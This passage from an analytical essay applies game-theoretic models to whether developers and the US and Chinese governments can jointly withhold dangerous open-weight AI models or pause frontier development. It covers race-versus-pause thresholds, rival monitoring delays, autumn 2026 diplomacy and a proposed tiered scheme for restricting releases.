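Withholding a model keeps its abilities from other people only until someone publishes an equally capable one. Suppose that five developers can each build a model with some dangerous ability, and that each holds it back with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table gives the chance for other numbers of developers and other levels of reliability:

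| Developers | Each holds back 80% of the time | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 96% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 82% |

Real developers watch one another, which can make the problem worse. Suppose that publishing earns a developer 2, and that every developer loses 4 if anyone makes the dangerous ability public. Every developer would prefer that nobody published. But if someone else publishes anyway, a developer that holds back loses 4 and also misses the gain of 2. Holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will too is above one half.

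Every developer may stop holding back if they become slightly less confident in each other or if a few more developers join them. If a developer thinks each of four others is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is 66%, so it holds back too. If it thinks each is only 80% likely to, the chance is 41% and it publishes. It also publishes if there are nine others at 90%, because the chance is then 39%.

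Governments could make restraint more likely by reducing the number of independent release decisions. If Washington controlled releases by all American developers and Beijing controlled releases by all Chinese ones, and each had a 90% chance of keeping its word, there would be an 81% chance that both held back. Adding France, where Mistral is based, would lower that to 73%. In December 2026, however, the American government's voluntary testing framework exempted open-weight models, so the government asked less of their developers than of developers of closed models.

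Firms have found it hard to hold back alone. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. Around the same time, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

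### When both countries would choose to pause

A more ambitious agreement would limit what the two countries develop as well as what they publish. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, sets out when it would be rational for each country to choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically important work.

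In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. The result depends on four quantities:

- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does as well as the winner to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it acts as luck in who wins.

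If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 in capability, but if it wins, it runs a 15% risk of disaster. They base the risk on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a disaster −C to both countries.

Let L be a country's chance of losing if both make the same choice. It will answer a pause with a pause if

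C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

and it will pause even if the other country races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1

In a winner-takes-all race between two equal countries, with σ at 0.1, if one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing. The first formula gives 1.6, so a mutual pause can last only if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The second formula gives 8.9. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did.

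The result changes as the frontrunner's lead grows:

| Lead, Δ | Only a race is stable | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | A race and a pause are both stable | Only a mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | Never | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | Never | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | C above 4.3 |
| 0.3 | Never | C below 3.9 | Never | C above 3.9 |

A frontrunner with a lead of 0.3 has a 95% chance of winning if both pause, so it gains little by racing. The laggard is then the obstacle to a joint pause, because racing is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion" and the case with two stable outcomes "Trust".

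A pause is easier when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. With equal countries, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 5.9. More luck in the race also makes a pause easier, because speed then does less to help a country win. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

The model's assumptions favour a pause. If both countries pause, one of them still wins, and does so with full care taken over safety. Delay does no harm, and no third country can get there first. Under these assumptions, both countries always get a higher payoff from a mutual pause than from a mutual race. Other payoffs can reverse this. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a case called "Deadlock", in which the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing and the risk of doom is very low. Both sides then prefer a mutual race, so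 neither would benefit from negotiating a mutual pause.

The value of C also depends on perception. Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a moratorium is limited but growing, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Much of that evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and none of it shows how Beijing weighs a loss of control against falling behind. Xi ended his July speech by calling for better measures against losing control of AI, but Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence in September 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment.

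### What open weights would do to a pause

The moratorium model doesn't include open weights, so their effect on a pause has to be inferred. Open weights could make a pause easier by reducing W, because a country that came second would lose less if it could download a model nearly as good as the winner's. Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, reports that the economist Jason Furman already thinks being first will matter only in some areas, while the risk of AI going rogue is shared. Widely available models would tend to make being first matter less for ordinary business uses.

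This argument has the same weakness as the hope that openness would lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' race. A military planner would have little reason to lower W unless the planner expected developers to publish the final model too.

Open weights could also shrink the lead, which could make a mutual pause more or less likely. If C is 3 and the lead is 0.3, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. If releases bring the two level, both might pause, but both might race instead. If C is 5, a mutual pause is certain with a lead of 0.3 but only one possible outcome at parity.

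The main counterargument is that open weights increase the number of parties that must comply. A country that could never have built a strong model from scratch might start from published weights and train them further. Roussel and colleagues expect that extra players would reduce the scope for a moratorium, though they solve their model only for two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about crowded markets also supports this argument, since firms in those markets keep racing even after success is no longer worth having.

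Going beyond the best published model takes chips and engineers, so being able to download that model doesn't put every country in the race. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. A pause on development would mainly have to bind the few countries with enough chips to train a better model, while a pause on publication would have to bind everyone who already has a dangerous model, including anyone who stole it.

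On balance, open weights probably make joint restraint harder. Publishing the weights immediately adds parties who would also have to hold back, but it reduces the winner's advantage only if future models are released openly too, which nobody has promised.

### Stopping when a rival is hard to watch

In the moratorium model, each country chooses once, but a real pause would last for years, and each side would need to know whether the other had stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this problem with two firms and suggest that their model may also apply to the United States and China.

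Each firm's profits grow while it keeps developing and shrink as its rival progresses. Development by either firm also risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm can stop only once, and the risk disappears when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where the risk outweighs what a firm can gain by continuing. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

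Delay weakens that assurance. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh work out a case in which profits grow at a rate α during development, a rival's progress erodes them at a rate β, disaster strikes at a rate λ, and firms discount the future at a rate r. The longest average delay at which stopping first is still worthwhile is

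(λ − α + β) / (rα)

If news takes longer than that, racing until disaster is an equilibrium. In the paper's example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, λ is 1 and r is 0.1. If these are yearly rates, a race leads to disaster after one year on average, yet firms can tolerate an average news delay of 15 years because they are so patient that they value even a small chance of safe profits highly. If firms are less patient and r is 0.5, the limit falls to three years. A government that worries mostly about the next election would need much faster news than one that plans for decades.

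Firms may also fear that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. An earlier version of *Racing to Ruin* shows that faster monitoring can then do harm before it does good. Both firms can stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow. Faster monitoring helps when one firm stops first, because the other responds sooner. But it undermines an agreed date, because each firm is tempted to continue past that date until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

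Suppose that each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. With the original values, stopping together works if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, and stopping first works if it takes less than about seven months. Between those delays, neither works and both firms race until disaster. The 8% figure is so low only because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example. More generally, a partial improvement in inspection could break an arms control agreement that relied on everyone stopping at once.

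*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race in which firms can pause and resume. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but there is one with restraint. In that equilibrium, the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of safety research. The follower keeps racing until it catches up, and the two then pause together. If states behaved like this, China's refusal to slow down while behind wouldn't prove that it would also refuse after catching up. Ding also lists *The simple game theory of AI race*, by Biais, Landier and Vives (2026), among the models in which what rivals can observe affects how much risk they take.

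An agreement not to publish weights would be much easier to monitor than an agreement to stop developing models. Anyone can see that a rival has released a model, but checking that a rival has stopped training models requires access to data centres or good intelligence. However, a release cannot be undone once it is detected, so monitoring helps only if the threat of a response deters the release.

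Withholding models could also make it harder to pause development later. American officials learn a lot about Chinese AI by downloading and testing it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If China withheld its best models from foreigners, the United States would know less about how far behind China was. Fudenberg and Koh find that such secrecy would make an informal slowdown harder to sustain. Confidential tests by both governments could replace some of the lost information.

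### What the two governments discussed in autumn 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. President Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI under human control. According to Voice of America, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

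None of these reported commitments concerns publishing models. An incident channel could still help if it gave each side earlier warning of the other's actions.

A deal to limit the release of open-weight models would restrict China more than the United States. The strongest American laboratories already keep their best models closed, so Washington would mainly have to restrain companies such as Amazon and Meta. China would have to restrain the firms that make its best-known models, and would lose much of their foreign reach. Beijing would probably want something in return, most likely access to chips. But more chips would help China train stronger models, which American export controls are meant to prevent.

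### Limiting only the most dangerous models

A narrower agreement could cover only the most sensitive models. In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times, which describes a summary in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice. More advanced technology would need a security review. The government would bar the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to use within China.

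The proposal, which isn't government policy, would apply only to developers capable of building the most dangerous models. If that meant three developers had to hold back instead of ten, each with an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would rise from 35% to 73%. Start-ups and poorer countries could keep using ordinary open models, and China would keep most of the goodwill it earns from them.

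Restricting weights to domestic use is the weakest part, because a download can't be confined to one country for long. Meta couldn't even confine the first Llama to approved researchers. To keep a model inside China, the government would have to limit it to hosted services or a few closely guarded copies.

Deciding which models belong in the top tier would also be difficult. Tests of the same model can give very different results, and each government would have a reason to judge its own developers leniently. Further training after release can give a model abilities it lacked when officials reviewed it. The two countries would at least need to agree on which abilities to test and let each other check the results, which could mean revealing how well their best models can hack.

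Restrictions have drawbacks even when the tests are accurate. Defenders would lose access to the strongest models that they can run privately, as Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 during its break-in. In September 2026, Amodei and other American executives backed a wider campaign to slow AI development. Critics of that campaign warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes. The same concern applies to a ban on publishing the best models, which would remove the free competitors that limit what closed laboratories can charge.

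The threshold would also have to rise with each release, like the floor in the 2025 diffusion rule. Kimi K3.1 Pro has already made a limit at the level of Mythos 5 nearly useless. To delay the spread of a new ability, the two governments would have to agree on a rule before any developer published a model with that ability.
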